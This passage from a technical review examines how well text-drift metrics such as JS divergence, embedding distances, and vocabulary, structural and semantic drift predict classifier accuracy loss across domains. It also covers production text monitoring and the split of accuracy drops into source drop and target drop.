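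The tagging correlations are far below those of 2010. With the same α, the correlation for Rényi divergence fell from 0.93 to 0.392. The later study predicted the accuracy drop instead of raw accuracy, and it kept only the 10,000 most frequent words, which probably removed many of the rare words that occur in a single domain. DistilBERT splits unfamiliar words into pieces, so missing words may harm it less than they harmed the older taggers. The eight tagging domains also came from four separately built treebanks, whose annotators may have labelled some words differently. The experiments differ in too many ways to show which of these differences mattered most.

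### How much single domains affect the correlations

The sentiment correlations are the highest in the table, but they depend heavily on the film reviews. Classifiers trained on other products lost 13 to 19 points on film reviews, while no classifier lost more than 9 points in the other 16 pairs.

A made-up "distance" that is 1 when the target is film reviews and 0 otherwise would have a Pearson correlation of about 0.87 with the accuracy drop, based on the scores in the paper's appendix. That is higher than the correlation for any of the 12 real distances, yet this measure would be useless for comparing cameras with baby products, or for any domain outside the experiment. A real distance can also get much of its correlation by putting film reviews far from everything else.

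The film reviews also limit how well a symmetric distance can predict the accuracy drop. The camera classifier lost 17 points on film reviews, while the film classifier lost 9 on camera reviews. Similarly, the baby products classifier lost 19 points on film reviews, while the film classifier lost 7 on baby product reviews. A symmetric distance has the same value in both directions, so at best it can track the average of the two drops.

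The appendix scores make it possible to calculate the highest Pearson correlation that any symmetric distance could reach:

| Task | Highest possible for a symmetric distance | JS divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging | about 0.68 | 0.407 |
| Entity recognition | about 0.54 | 0.484 |
| Sentiment | about 0.7 | 0.709 |

(The tagging figure leaves out weblogs, because the printed scores for the weblog model nearly duplicate those of another model and may be a copying error. The sentiment figure is approximate because the scores are rounded.)

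If Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues used Pearson's coefficient, JS did about as well on sentiment as a symmetric distance can and came close on entity recognition. Its lower correlation on entity recognition is then mostly due to the data. A symmetric distance has the same value in both directions, so it can't reflect losses that depend on which domain the model was trained on. Models trained on other text lost between 38 and 57 points on tweets, while the model trained on tweets lost at most 17 on other text and gained 16 on news.

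Tagging had more room for improvement, and no distance came close to the limit. Differences in labelling between the treebanks could be part of the reason, because a distance between texts doesn't measure them.

KL divergence depends on direction, but it didn't track the accuracy drop better than JS divergence. Its correlation with the drop was 0.715 on sentiment, almost the same as for JS, and 0.384 on entity recognition, lower than for JS.

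With so few domains, small differences between correlations mean little. If the 56 entity-recognition pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the best correlation, MMD's 0.495, would run from about 0.27 to 0.67. The correlations for nine of the other 11 distances fall inside that interval. And the pairs aren't independent. Each domain appears in 14 of them, so one unusual dataset, such as the tweets, affects a quarter of the pairs.

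One way to allow for this is to shuffle the domain names, so that each domain keeps all its drops but gets another domain's distances, and check how often the shuffled correlation is as high as the real one. Five domains have only 120 possible orders, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.008 however strong the relationship is. A simpler check is to leave out one domain at a time and recompute the correlation. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues report neither check, so it isn't clear how much the correlation of 0.709 depends on the film reviews.

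### One dataset is not one domain

All of these correlations treat each dataset as a single domain, which the silhouette scores of Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues call into question. To compute a text's score, let a be its average distance to the other texts in its own dataset, and b its average distance to the texts in the nearest other dataset. The score is

(b − a) / (the larger of a and b)

If a is 0.5 and b is 0.4, the score is −0.2, so the text is on average 20% closer to another dataset than to its own.

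The scores for JS were close to zero, which sparse word counts might explain. Sparse counts can't explain the clearly negative scores for three of the embedding distances. Cosine distance, Wasserstein distance and CORAL had average scores between −0.14 and −0.28 across the three tasks. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues conclude that the datasets are not distinct domains, and recommend grouping texts by their embeddings and treating the groups as domains.

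But two datasets with a negative score can still contain different kinds of text. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the source's mean cosine distance is 0.5 from itself and 0.293 from the target, so the score is −0.41, even though a classifier could separate the two datasets perfectly.

Domain classifiers separate real review categories fairly well. The PAD values that Elsahar and Gallé plotted for their sentiment domains imply that their domain classifier was at least 82% accurate. Wide variation within datasets is therefore a better explanation for the silhouette scores, since a typical text can be far from much of its own dataset.

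Plank and van Noord found something similar in parsing. The *Wall Street Journal* collection, which researchers often treat as one domain of news text, also contains letters, essays and short verse. When they chose training articles with the same human-assigned genre or topic label as the test article, the parser did little better than with random articles. Choosing articles with similar word frequencies or topic distributions worked significantly better.

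They then mixed the newspaper articles with biomedical abstracts and texts from the Brown corpus, a general collection of American English, and chose training articles by topic distribution, without using the name of the collection each article came from. The table compares this with training only on the test set's own collection.

| Test set | Chosen by topic distribution | Own collection only |
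|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 87.1% | 87.5% |
| Brown corpus | 81.8% | 81.6% |
| Biomedical abstracts | 86.8% | 86.6% |

Knowing the source of each article gave almost no advantage over comparing the articles themselves.

This limits what a single score for a whole dataset can predict. Suppose 80% of the camera reviews read like book reviews and cause no extra errors, while the other 20% are technical comparisons on which the classifier loses 25 points of accuracy. The overall loss is 5 points. Another set of reviews might be slightly unusual throughout and lose only 1 point, yet be just as far from the book reviews.

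Clustering the camera reviews and measuring each cluster's distance separately could reveal the technical comparisons. But each cluster contains fewer texts, so its distance has more sampling noise. To forecast each cluster's accuracy loss, the shop would also need labelled examples showing how distance relates to accuracy for clusters.

Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues suggest that distances predict accuracy drops better when datasets are better separated. With JS, both the silhouette scores and the best correlations rise from tagging to entity recognition to sentiment. But three tasks are too few to test this, and the pattern differs for embedding distances. With cosine distance, for example, entity recognition has a lower silhouette score than tagging.

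### Translation and unfamiliar types of entity

Khiu and colleagues found a correlation almost as high as those of 2010 in machine translation. They analysed results for mBART, a multilingual model, fine-tuned to translate English into Kannada, Gujarati, Hindi, Sinhala or Tamil. The training text was either the Bible or official text (Sri Lankan government documents or news from the Indian prime minister's website). The test texts came from the same sources and from Wikipedia. The team measured translation quality with spBLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference translation.

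JS divergence between training and test text had a correlation of −0.92 with spBLEU. The amount of training data had a correlation of 0.25, and none of the six measures of distance between languages had a correlation above 0.09 in absolute value. The low correlations for language distance are weak evidence about languages in general, because the five languages were all about equally far from English on most of these measures.

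The result for JS depends largely on including tests where the training and test text came from the same source. Among the 99 scores that Khiu and colleagues print, those from same-source tests range from 12.0 to 49.5, and the rest from 0.2 to 19.9. A variable that records only whether the sources matched would have a correlation of about 0.86 with spBLEU. We can predict without a distance measure that a model trained on the Bible will translate the Bible better than government reports. The p-values in the paper suggest that the −0.92 for JS comes from a larger set of runs, so the two correlations aren't exactly comparable.

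JS is less useful for forecasting quality on unfamiliar text. A straight-line fit based on JS had an RMSE of 5.6 points across all tests, larger than the average score of 4.2 on mismatched text. A low divergence didn't guarantee good translations either. When training and test text both came from Sinhala government documents, the score ranged from 21.7 with 1,000 training sentences to 49.5 with 50,000.

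The entity-recognition study by Nguyen and colleagues found a much weaker relationship. KL divergence accounted for 19% of the variation in the system's F-score, which corresponds to a correlation of about −0.44. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues found a correlation of similar strength, 0.384, between KL divergence and the drop in entity-recognition performance, although the two studies used different models and measured different outcomes.

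Their system had to find types of entity that were missing from its training examples. The literature domain, for instance, has its own labels for books and poems, and the system had to assign them by comparing each word with an embedding of the label's name. Its average F-score on new domains was 0.23, compared with 0.70 to 0.89 when it was trained and tested on the same domain. Some of that gap comes from the new labels. KL divergence compares only the words in the texts, so new labels don't change its value.

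## Can a drift metric tell which single inputs a model will get wrong?

A drift metric can pick out likely mistakes fairly well if it uses the model's own embeddings. Metrics that need only the text do little better than chance, though the best of them make smaller errors when forecasting accuracy on a whole new domain. Most of this evidence comes from the 2023 study by Chang and colleagues.

Chang and colleagues suspected that a single distance mixes several kinds of difference, and that a model may be sensitive to only some of them. So they split drift into three components.

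### Vocabulary, structural and semantic drift

Vocabulary drift measures how rare a text's content words are in the training set. Content words are nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs and interjections, without stop words. For a text with n of them,

vocabulary drift = −(1/n) × Σ log₂ P_train(w)

where P_train(w) is the share of w among all content words in the training set. Take the camera review "The battery died quickly", and suppose that in the book reviews "battery" is one content word in 16,384, "died" one in 1,024 and "quickly" one in 4,096. The words contribute 14, 10 and 12 bits, so the vocabulary drift is their average, 12 bits.

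This is the unigram cross-entropy described earlier, restricted to content words. Chang and colleagues print the formula without the minus sign, which would give −12. The forecasts are the same either way, because the regression that uses the score can reverse the sign of its coefficient. Chang and colleagues also don't give a smoothing rule, which matters more in practice because a content word missing from the training set makes the drift infinite.

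Structural drift applies the same idea to grammar. A tagging program replaces each word with its part of speech. A 5-gram model, which predicts each tag from the four before it, then learns which sequences are common in the training set:

structural drift = −(1/n) × Σ log₂ P_train(tagᵢ | tagᵢ₋₄, …, tagᵢ₋₁)

"The battery died quickly" and "The hero wept silently" have the same part-of-speech sequence (determiner, noun, verb, adverb), so they have the same structural drift. A camera review written as a list of specifications would have higher structural drift if book reviewers seldom write that way.

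Semantic drift measures how much the meanings of familiar words have changed. For example, "flash" may mean a flash of insight in a book review but a light in a camera review. For each content word that a text shares with the training set, the metric averages the cosine distances between the word's contextual embedding in the text and its embeddings in the training set. It then averages the results over all the shared words. The embeddings come from RoBERTa before any fine-tuning. If the only shared words are "flash", with an average distance of 0.4, and "bright", with 0.2, the semantic drift is 0.3.

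Semantic drift covers only one kind of change in meaning, as Chang and colleagues acknowledge. They give the example of "I saw the doctor" and "I took a trip to the hospital", which have similar meanings but different words and structures, so none of the three components would detect the similarity. Semantic drift also has the weakness of mean pairwise distances. A word with many uses in the training set is, on average, some distance from every new occurrence, even one in another book review.

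The components overlap somewhat. Their correlations with one another ranged from 0.10 to 0.50 across the datasets.

### From scores for single texts to a forecast

Chang and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a model with about 123 million parameters, separately on each source domain. They used three collections:

- Amazon reviews by product category, for sentiment classification, with up to 100,000 reviews per category.
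- Amazon reviews by year, for the same task, with about 33,000 training reviews and 5,000 evaluation reviews per year. They tested each model only on later years, as would happen in use.
- MultiNLI, in which a model judges how one sentence relates to another, for example whether it follows from it. There were five training domains and ten evaluation domains, including government documents and telephone transcripts, with about 2,000 examples in each evaluation set.

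Their forecasts, as explained earlier, come from a logistic regression fitted only to labelled source texts:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + b × drift)))

With several metrics, each has its own coefficient b. The accuracy forecast is the mean of P(correct) over the target texts.

A standard logistic regression's average predicted probability equals the model's actual accuracy on the data used to fit the regression. If the new texts have the same drift scores as the old ones, the forecast is therefore the source accuracy, and any loss it predicts comes from a change in the scores.

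The table gives the results on new domains. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance. "Error" is the RMSE of the accuracy forecasts as a percentage of the RMSE from assuming that accuracy doesn't change.

| Metric | Categories: AUC | Categories: error | Years: AUC | Years: error | MultiNLI: AUC | MultiNLI: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token JS divergence | 0.517 | 98% | 0.528 | 106% | 0.503 | 119% |
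| Token cross-entropy | 0.551 | 71% | 0.557 | 97% | 0.512 | 97% |
| Cosine distance, pretrained embeddings | 0.558 | 94% | 0.559 | 92% | 0.508 | 108% |
| The three metrics above together | 0.557 | 70% | 0.562 | 142% | 0.514 | 100% |
| Vocabulary drift | 0.570 | 52% | 0.571 | 106% | 0.500 | 82% |
| Structural drift | 0.575 | 91% | 0.581 | 146% | 0.531 | 81% |
| Semantic drift | 0.591 | 58% | 0.586 | 110% | 0.521 | 79% |
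| All three components | 0.601 | 52% | 0.596 | 85% | 0.531 | 81% |
| Cosine distance, fine-tuned embeddings | 0.822 | 82% | 0.834 | 237% | 0.683 | 142% |

The fine-tuned distances rank texts far better than the other metrics. They keep most of this ability in new domains, since their AUCs on source text were only slightly higher (0.845, 0.852 and 0.699). Among the model-agnostic metrics, the three components together have the best or tied-best AUCs, but these are not far above chance.

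If a classifier gets 100 of 1,000 camera reviews wrong and the shop's staff have time to check 100 reviews, a random selection would contain about 10 of the mistakes. The 100 most doubtful reviews would contain about 17 mistakes at an AUC of 0.601 and about 42 at 0.822, assuming the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width.

The pattern reverses for forecasting accuracy, where fine-tuned distances did worse than the three components on every dataset, with about twice the error on average. On the years data and MultiNLI, assuming no change in accuracy gave better forecasts than fine-tuned distances did. Vocabulary drift had an AUC of exactly 0.500 on MultiNLI, so it ranked examples no better than chance, yet its forecasts had just over half the error of those from fine-tuned distances.

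The table shows a clear benefit from combining the three drift components only for forecasts across years, where each component alone did worse than assuming no change. Vocabulary drift alone did as well as all three together on product categories and almost as well on MultiNLI. Chang and colleagues draw the broader conclusion that splitting drift into three components improves the forecasts.

Counting only content words seems to have mattered more. Vocabulary drift differs from token cross-entropy only in this restriction and in how it splits text into words. Its error was lower than token cross-entropy's on product categories (52% versus 71%) and MultiNLI (82% versus 97%), but higher across years (106% versus 97%).

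Semantic drift and pretrained embeddings both use the RoBERTa model from which Chang and colleagues built their classifiers, so, as they point out, the results for these two metrics may also be somewhat optimistic. An unrelated encoder might have done worse.

A later result that seems to contradict theirs has little bearing on these metrics. Rammouz and colleagues call drift metrics inconsistent for ranking domains, but one of their baselines, "Semantic Drift", measures the highest similarity between the embedding of the predicted label and the embeddings of the possible labels. If the prediction is one of the possible labels, that similarity is always 1, whatever the text.

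### How a ranking can be right while the level is wrong

The same drift scores can rank texts well and still give a bad forecast. Suppose, for example, that 80% of book reviews are plain, with a drift score of 0.2, and the classifier gets 95% of them right. The other 20% are sarcastic, with a score of 0.4, and the classifier gets 75% of them right. Its overall accuracy is 91%. A logistic regression fitted to these reviews predicts an accuracy of exactly 95% at a score of 0.2 and 75% at 0.4.

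The camera reviews have the same mix of plain and sarcastic text, and the classifier does equally well on each kind. But words such as "lens" and "aperture" raise every score by 0.1.

| Reviews | Drift score | Predicted accuracy | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Book, plain | 0.2 | 95% | 95% |
| Book, sarcastic | 0.4 | 75% | 75% |
| Camera, plain | 0.3 | 88% | 95% |
| Camera, sarcastic | 0.5 | 54% | 75% |

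Every plain camera review still ranks above every sarcastic one, so the AUC is 0.70 in both domains. But the accuracy forecast falls from 91% to 82%, while the true accuracy stays at 91%. The regression was fitted to score differences between book reviews, then applied to a score difference between books and cameras that had another cause.

The forecast error depends on the slope of the regression. If the slope were a tenth as steep, the same increase of 0.1 would lower the forecast by less than one point. Metrics that rank source texts well tend to have steep slopes, so a shift that affects the whole domain changes their forecasts a lot, while metrics that rank poorly usually have shallow slopes and forecasts that stay near the source accuracy, which limits their error. This would explain the result for vocabulary drift on MultiNLI, though Chang and colleagues don't report the slopes. They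 instead attribute the result to fine-tuning, which they say rearranges the embeddings in a way that keeps relative distances informative but breaks the link between raw distances and accuracy.

The telephone-to-fiction case described earlier may be an example. Accuracy fell from 87.9% to 84.1%. Fine-tuned distances ranked the texts fairly well, but the accuracy they predicted was off by 7.2 points, so it was either 76.9% or 91.3%. The lower value would overestimate the drop, as happened with the camera reviews, and the higher one would predict a gain instead of a loss.

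Researchers had already seen the same gap in classifiers' confidence scores. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016) found that classifiers tend to give higher probabilities to their right answers than to their wrong ones, but that the probabilities are misleading if read literally. A classifier of handwritten digits gave its answers 91% confidence when its input was random noise.

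### The forecast errors in percentage points

Percentages of a baseline error hide how small some of these errors are. Chang and colleagues report the mean and standard deviation of the accuracy changes, which is enough to convert them approximately. The changes were −1.04 ± 1.02 points between product categories, −0.20 ± 0.57 between years and −1.83 ± 2.91 between MultiNLI domains. The RMSE of assuming no change is the square root of the squared mean plus the squared standard deviation. For product categories, that is

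√(1.04² + 1.02²) = 1.46 points

Multiplying by the percentages in the table gives the other errors. The second row below is an added comparison, a forecast that always predicts the average change. Its error is the standard deviation of the changes.

| Forecast | Categories | Years | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.5 | 0.6 | 3.4 |
| Average change | 1.0 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| Token JS divergence | 1.4 | 0.6 | 4.1 |
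| All three components | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuned distances | 1.2 | 1.4 | 4.9 |

The three components improve the forecasts by about 0.7 points for categories, 0.1 for years and 0.7 for MultiNLI, compared with assuming no change. Chang and colleagues also report a 16.8% lower error on average than the best earlier metric for each dataset, a reduction of roughly 0.3, 0.04 and 0.5 points respectively.

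A team with labels in only one domain couldn't use the average change as a forecast, because it wouldn't know the average, but the comparison still helps show what the metrics detect. On MultiNLI, the three components did hardly better than guessing the average change. Most of their advantage there could have come from expecting some loss everywhere, with little success in telling which domains would lose more. Product categories provide better evidence, since 0.8 points is clearly below 1.0. Token cross-entropy, at 71% of the baseline, was no better than guessing the average change.

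The results across years are weak evidence for or against any metric, because accuracy changed so little. If a classifier is 93% accurate, its measured accuracy on 5,000 reviews has a standard error of about 0.36 percentage points, and the difference between two such measurements has a standard error of about 0.5 points. The observed changes had a standard deviation of 0.57 points, so most of the variation between years could be sampling noise, which no drift metric can forecast.

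Larger drops in accuracy would make a better test. Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues saw classifiers lose 13 to 19 points when moved from reviews of other products to film reviews. A regression fitted on one domain might be more useful when losses are that large, or it might fail badly because it must extrapolate further. Chang and colleagues used only simple logistic regressions, and they suggest that more complex classifiers, or extra inputs such as text length, might improve the predictions.

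### Scoring incoming text in production

Software for monitoring deployed models already scores texts by embedding distance. Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2021), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, describe a service from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business. For text, they suggest the following procedure:

1. Compute one embedding for each training text by averaging BERT's word embeddings, and store them all.
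2. For each incoming text, compute its average cosine similarity to the stored embeddings.
3. Average these similarities over a monitoring window, such as an hour, and send an alert if the result is below a chosen threshold.

The AWS tutorial *Detect NLP data drift using custom Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* uses a similar score differently, to report each individual sentence whose average similarity is below 0.5.

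Nigenda and colleagues tested other parts of the service. They simulated a retraining policy, found that capturing data changed processor and memory use by less than 1%, and used a dataset of personal records to measure how reliably the service raises alarms about bias. None of these tests shows whether the text alert goes off when accuracy falls.

Chang and colleagues' evidence supports flagging single texts, as long as the embeddings come from the fine-tuned classifier. Pretrained embeddings had AUCs of 0.558, 0.559 and 0.508, so texts flagged with them would contain only slightly more mistakes than a random sample. Fine-tuning the encoder therefore matters a great deal for this use, although Nigenda and colleagues treat it as optional.

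Reading the hourly average as a sign of lower accuracy has much less support. In the invented example, the average drift score rises from 0.24 for book reviews to 0.34 for camera reviews, so a threshold of 0.3 would trigger an alert even though accuracy hasn't changed. The average can still show that the incoming text is different, which may be a good reason to read some of it.

Even for single texts, low similarity to the training set may not be the right warning sign. Fine-tuning tends to put complaints in one cluster and favourable reviews in another. Suppose half of the training texts are at (1, 0) and half at (0, 1), as in the earlier two-dimensional example. Each training text then has an average similarity of 0.5 to the training set, while a review halfway between the clusters, at (0.707, 0.707), has an average similarity of 0.707. A monitor that flags low similarity would miss this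 review, although it is probably the kind the classifier is most likely to misclassify.

The AUCs in the table can't rule this out, because the regression learns from labelled source texts whether larger distances go with wrong or right answers and produces a good ranking either way. Chang and colleagues don't report which direction it found. A fixed rule that treats low similarity as bad would rank inputs poorly if larger distances went with right answers.

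The relationship between drift and failures did change direction in a newer experiment with another kind of drift score. *PromptShift-CRC* (2026) tested whether unusual prompts came with more violations in a method for controlling the risk of bad outputs from language models. On MMLU, a collection of exam questions, the violation rate was 2.4 points higher for the tenth of steps with the most drift than for the rest. On prompts that can lead a model to write offensive text, it was 4.4 points lower with GPT-2 and 2.7 points lower with Qwen2.5-0.5B. The paper therefore treats drift as a measure of how unusual a prompt is, not as a warning of violations.

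The sample report in the AWS tutorial shows how hard a flag is to interpret without labels. The classifier was a BERT model fine-tuned on examples from linguistics publications to judge whether sentences are grammatical. The monitor flagged three everyday sentences, including "Thanks so much for driving me home", which had an average similarity of 0.37. All three look grammatical and easy to judge. The tutorial suggests retraining based on such reports, but it doesn't say whether the classifier got the sentences wrong. It also gives no scores for unseen sentences from the original collection, so readers can't tell whether 0.37 is unusually low.

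The shop could avoid both problems by testing the score on labelled book reviews that the classifier hasn't seen, which would show whether mistakes are more common at low or high similarity. It could then set the threshold to flag only as many reviews as the staff can check. The right threshold may differ for camera reviews, but the staff can keep their workload steady by checking the hundred most doubtful reviews each day.

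Monitoring methods in general are often weakly tested. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 gave no formal evaluation, 24 reported offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluated monitoring in live use.

AWS closed Model Monitor to new customers on 30 July 2026. As a replacement, AWS's *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor availability change* recommends open-source tools that compare the distribution of each input feature with its distribution in the training data. By default, the batch version sends an alert when more than 30% of the features have drifted. This alert also applies to the whole batch, so it can't pick out single inputs. The tools measure accuracy separately, once the correct labels arrive.

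## Does accuracy fall because the new domain is distant or because it is harder?

Accuracy can fall for either reason, and the accuracy drop as usually measured combines both. A classifier trained on book reviews may do badly on film reviews because film reviews differ from its training text, or because they are hard to classify even for a classifier trained on them. The distance between the texts could plausibly predict the first kind of loss, but there is little reason to expect it to predict the second.

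### Source drop and target drop

Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, separated the two kinds of loss using a benchmark of seven language tasks, each with several domains. Their study covers over 14,000 domain shifts and 21 models. Some models were fine-tuned on labelled source text, and the others were few-shot models, which are large language models given a few labelled examples in the prompt instead of being trained on them.

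They use three quantities:

- **Source drop** is the model's accuracy on its source domain minus its accuracy on the target. This is the accuracy drop used in most of the experiments described so far.
- **Target drop** is the accuracy of a model trained on the target, tested on the target, minus the accuracy of the source-trained model there.
- **In-domain difference** is the source-trained model's accuracy on the source minus the target-trained model's accuracy on the target.

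The target-trained model's accuracy cancels when the last two are added, so

source drop = target drop + in-domain difference

(One line in the paper's appendix has the signs the wrong way round.)

Suppose a classifier trained on book reviews gets 95% of book reviews right but only 85% of camera reviews, while one trained on camera reviews gets 86% of camera reviews right. The source drop is the first classifier's 10-point loss between book and camera reviews. The target drop is the 1-point gap between the two classifiers on camera reviews. The other 9 points are the in-domain difference, the gap between each classifier's accuracy on the domain it was trained on. Labeling thousands of camera reviews to train a new classifier would therefore raise accuracy on them by only one point.

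Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues' F-scores for books and films show how much the choice of reference point can matter. The table gives the scores in points.

| | Book classifier on films | Film classifier on books |
|---|---|---|
| Score on its own domain | 92 | 83 |
| Score on the other domain | 79 | 84 |
| Score of a classifier trained on that other domain | 83 | 92 |
| Source drop | 13 | −1 |
| Target drop | 4 | 8 |
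| In-domain difference | 9 | −9 |

The film classifier transfers perfectly and the book classifier transfers badly when measured by source drop, but the film classifier is the worse of the two when measured by target drop. It seems to do well on books only because books are easier.

The idea of using the target as the reference point is older. *WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of real-world distribution shifts, gives the example of a model that finds heads of wheat in photographs. If wheat grows more densely in the target region, the heads are harder to pick out, and accuracy would be lower there even for a model trained on photographs from that region. *WILDS* therefore recommends testing a source-trained model and a target-trained model on target data. But a fair comparison needs a target training set as large as the source's, which none of its datasets had. Where possible, *WILDS* instead trained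 the second model on a mixture of source and target data.

Where models could be trained on a mix of source and target data, they did well on both, so harder test data did not explain the losses. This seems to conflict with Calderon and colleagues, who found that a harder target often explains a large source drop. But the datasets in the earlier benchmark were deliberately chosen because the shift caused large losses, so its results don't show how common such losses are.

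### How well JS divergence tracks each drop

Calderon and colleagues measured distance with the JS divergence between word frequencies, following a comparison of 12 metrics by Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues. The table shows the Spearman correlations between this distance and the two drops for fine-tuned models on five of the tasks. Aspect-based sentiment concerns opinions about particular features of a product, such as its battery. Inference means judging whether one sentence follows from another.

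| Task | Source drop | Target drop |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Aspect-based sentiment | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Title generation | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Inference | 0.02 | 0.16 |
| Question answering | −0.02 | 0.02 |

JS correlates with the target drop at least as strongly as with the source drop on every task, and much more strongly on sentiment and title generation. In-domain difference has a correlation of 0.51 to 0.98 with the source drop, depending on the task.

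JS predicts one component of the sentiment losses fairly well, but the total only moderately well. On inference and question answering, it is almost useless for predicting either drop.

### Why a symmetric distance misses difficulty

Calderon and colleagues' definitions can explain the gap between the two columns, though the paper doesn't derive it. JS divergence is the same in both directions, while in-domain difference changes sign. It is 9 points from books to films and −9 points from films to books. If the JS divergence between them is 0.2, its products with in-domain difference are 1.8 and −1.8, which sum to zero. The same is true of every pair of domains, and in-domain difference also averages zero, so its covariance with JS over all ordered pairs is exactly zero.

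The source drop is the target drop plus the in-domain difference, so it follows that

covariance of JS with source drop = covariance of JS with target drop

A Pearson correlation is a covariance divided by both standard deviations. Therefore

correlation with source drop = correlation with target drop × (standard deviation of target drop / standard deviation of source drop)

In-domain difference acts as noise here because it can spread out the source drops without helping JS predict them. For example, the source drops for books and films in the table are 13 and −1, and the target drops are 4 and 8. Both pairs average 6. A symmetric distance is the same in both directions, so the best prediction from it is 6 each way, which is off by 7 points for the source drops and by 2 for the target drops.

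On sentiment, the ratio of the two correlations is 0.43 / 0.73 = 0.59. If these were Pearson correlations, the source drops would be about 1.7 times as spread out as the target drops. They are Spearman correlations, so this figure is only a rough guide, although JS and in-domain difference are still exactly uncorrelated when both are converted to ranks.

The argument applies to any symmetric metric, including PAD, MMD and centroid distance. A metric that depends on direction, such as KL divergence, could do better, but only if it tends to be higher when the new domain is the harder one. The formula doesn't ensure this, and KL did no better than JS in the experiments of Ramesh Kashyap and colleagues.

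Losses can also depend on direction in object detection. Chakraborty et al. (2026), in *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, trained object detectors on one image dataset and tested them on others. For many pairs of datasets, the loss was much larger in one direction than in the other, and detectors did especially badly when moved to driving scenes. They warn that reporting only one direction can hide the harder one.

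The cancellation requires both directions of every pair. It doesn't hold when experimenters test models only on later years, as Chang and colleagues did with Amazon reviews, or when a team has one source domain and several possible targets. Suppose three targets lie at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 from the book reviews, with target drops of 1, 2 and 3 points. Adding in-domain differences of 0, 4 and 8 gives source drops of 1, 6 and 11, so distance still ranks the targets correctly. If the differences are 8, 4 and 0 instead, the source drops are 9, 6 and 3, and distance ranks the targets in reverse order.

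### Is in-domain difference really difficulty?

In-domain difference and source drop are highly correlated partly because both are calculated from the model's accuracy on its source. The correlations are therefore weaker evidence than they seem that difficulty is the main cause of accuracy loss. If source accuracy, target-trained accuracy and cross-domain accuracy were unrelated random numbers with equal spread, in-domain difference would still correlate with source drop at about 0.5. The lowest reported correlation, 0.51, could be entirely due to the shared source accuracy. JS isn't calculated from accuracies, so its correlations don't have this problem.

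A value near 0.98 is harder to dismiss, because it occurs only when source-trained models do well and badly on the same targets as target-trained models. Most of the variation in source drop then comes from how well any model can do on the target.

But a low score for the target-trained model can have causes other than difficult text, such as fewer training examples or more annotation mistakes in the target domain. Suppose one model gets 90% right in both domains, and another, trained in the second domain on too few labels, gets 80% right in both. Neither model loses accuracy when it moves, so both source drops are zero. Yet the target drop is −10 points from the first domain to the second and 10 points in the other direction, because it reflects the difference between the two training sets. Here a symmetric distance would have a better chance of predicting the source drop, and calling the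 second domain "harder" would be wrong. Calderon and colleagues propose the target drop as a complement to the source drop, and this example is a good reason to keep both.

Measuring difficulty as in-domain difference also requires labelled target text, some to train a model and some to test it. Anyone with that much labelled text can measure the source classifier's accuracy on it directly, so in-domain difference can't replace a drift metric.

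The shop also has good reason to care about the source drop, whatever its cause, because misreading a complaint affects the customer the same way whether the review was unfamiliar or difficult. The shop knows how accurate its classifier is on book reviews, so it can forecast accuracy by subtracting the predicted source drop from that figure. It can't do the same with the target drop, which it would have to subtract from the unknown accuracy of a classifier that doesn't exist yet. If a metric correctly predicted the 4-point target drop from books to films, and the shop subtracted it from the book classifier's 92%, it would expect an accuracy of 88%, but the actual accuracy is 79%.

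This makes the 0.73 correlation for sentiment much less useful in practice. It is good evidence that word frequencies reflect how much unfamiliar text lowers a classifier's accuracy, but for predicting the classifier's accuracy on new reviews, the relevant correlation is 0.43.

The target drop is more useful for deciding how to respond to a loss. In the books and films example, training on labelled film reviews would recover 4 of the 13 points. Recovering the other 9 would require a stronger model or people to check the doubtful reviews.

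### Small drops and few-shot models

The benchmark's correlations between distance and accuracy drop are weaker where the drops are small, for both fine-tuned and few-shot models. Distance may still matter in these cases, since measurement error can hide the relationship when true drops differ by only a point or two.

Measurement error is a particular problem for the few-shot results, because Calderon and colleagues used only three domains per task and 200 test examples per domain. An accuracy of 85% measured on 200 examples has a standard error of about 2.5 points, and the difference between two such accuracies has one of about 3.6 points. If the true source drops have a standard deviation of 2 points, even a metric that tracked them perfectly would correlate with the measured drops at only about 0.5. If their standard deviation were 10 points, the correlation would be about 0.94. (Target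 drops are less noisy, because both accuracies come from the same test examples.)

Three domains also give only six ordered pairs, and JS takes only three values across them because it is symmetric. Testing more language models adds more accuracy drops but no new distances. A few-shot correlation for a single task is therefore weak evidence, whether it is high or low.

JS may also have less to predict for few-shot models, because a few examples in a prompt change a model much less than fine-tuning does. Swapping book examples for camera examples may make little difference to the model's answers. Calderon and colleagues found that fine-tuned models did better within a domain, but few-shot models often overtook them on new domains. If a few-shot model's target drop is close to zero, nearly all of its source drop is in-domain difference, which JS can't predict over all ordered pairs.

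Rammouz and colleagues had similar trouble ranking domains with nearly equal accuracies, though confusing two such domains also costs little.

### Estimating difficulty without target labels

Distance does not measure difficulty, so a second measure that estimates difficulty without target labels would be useful. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* offers one candidate. It splits an accuracy loss into three parts: the extra loss from inputs that are familiar from the source but harder than average, the loss from a change in P(y|x), and the loss from inputs that are rare or absent in the source. Computing all three requires target labels, but the first requires only labelled source data and unlabelled target data.

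The calculation has three steps:

1. Train a domain classifier on equal numbers of source and target texts, as for PAD.
2. Weight every labelled source text by the probability, according to the domain classifier, that it came from the target.
3. Compute the task model's error on the weighted source texts and subtract its ordinary source error.

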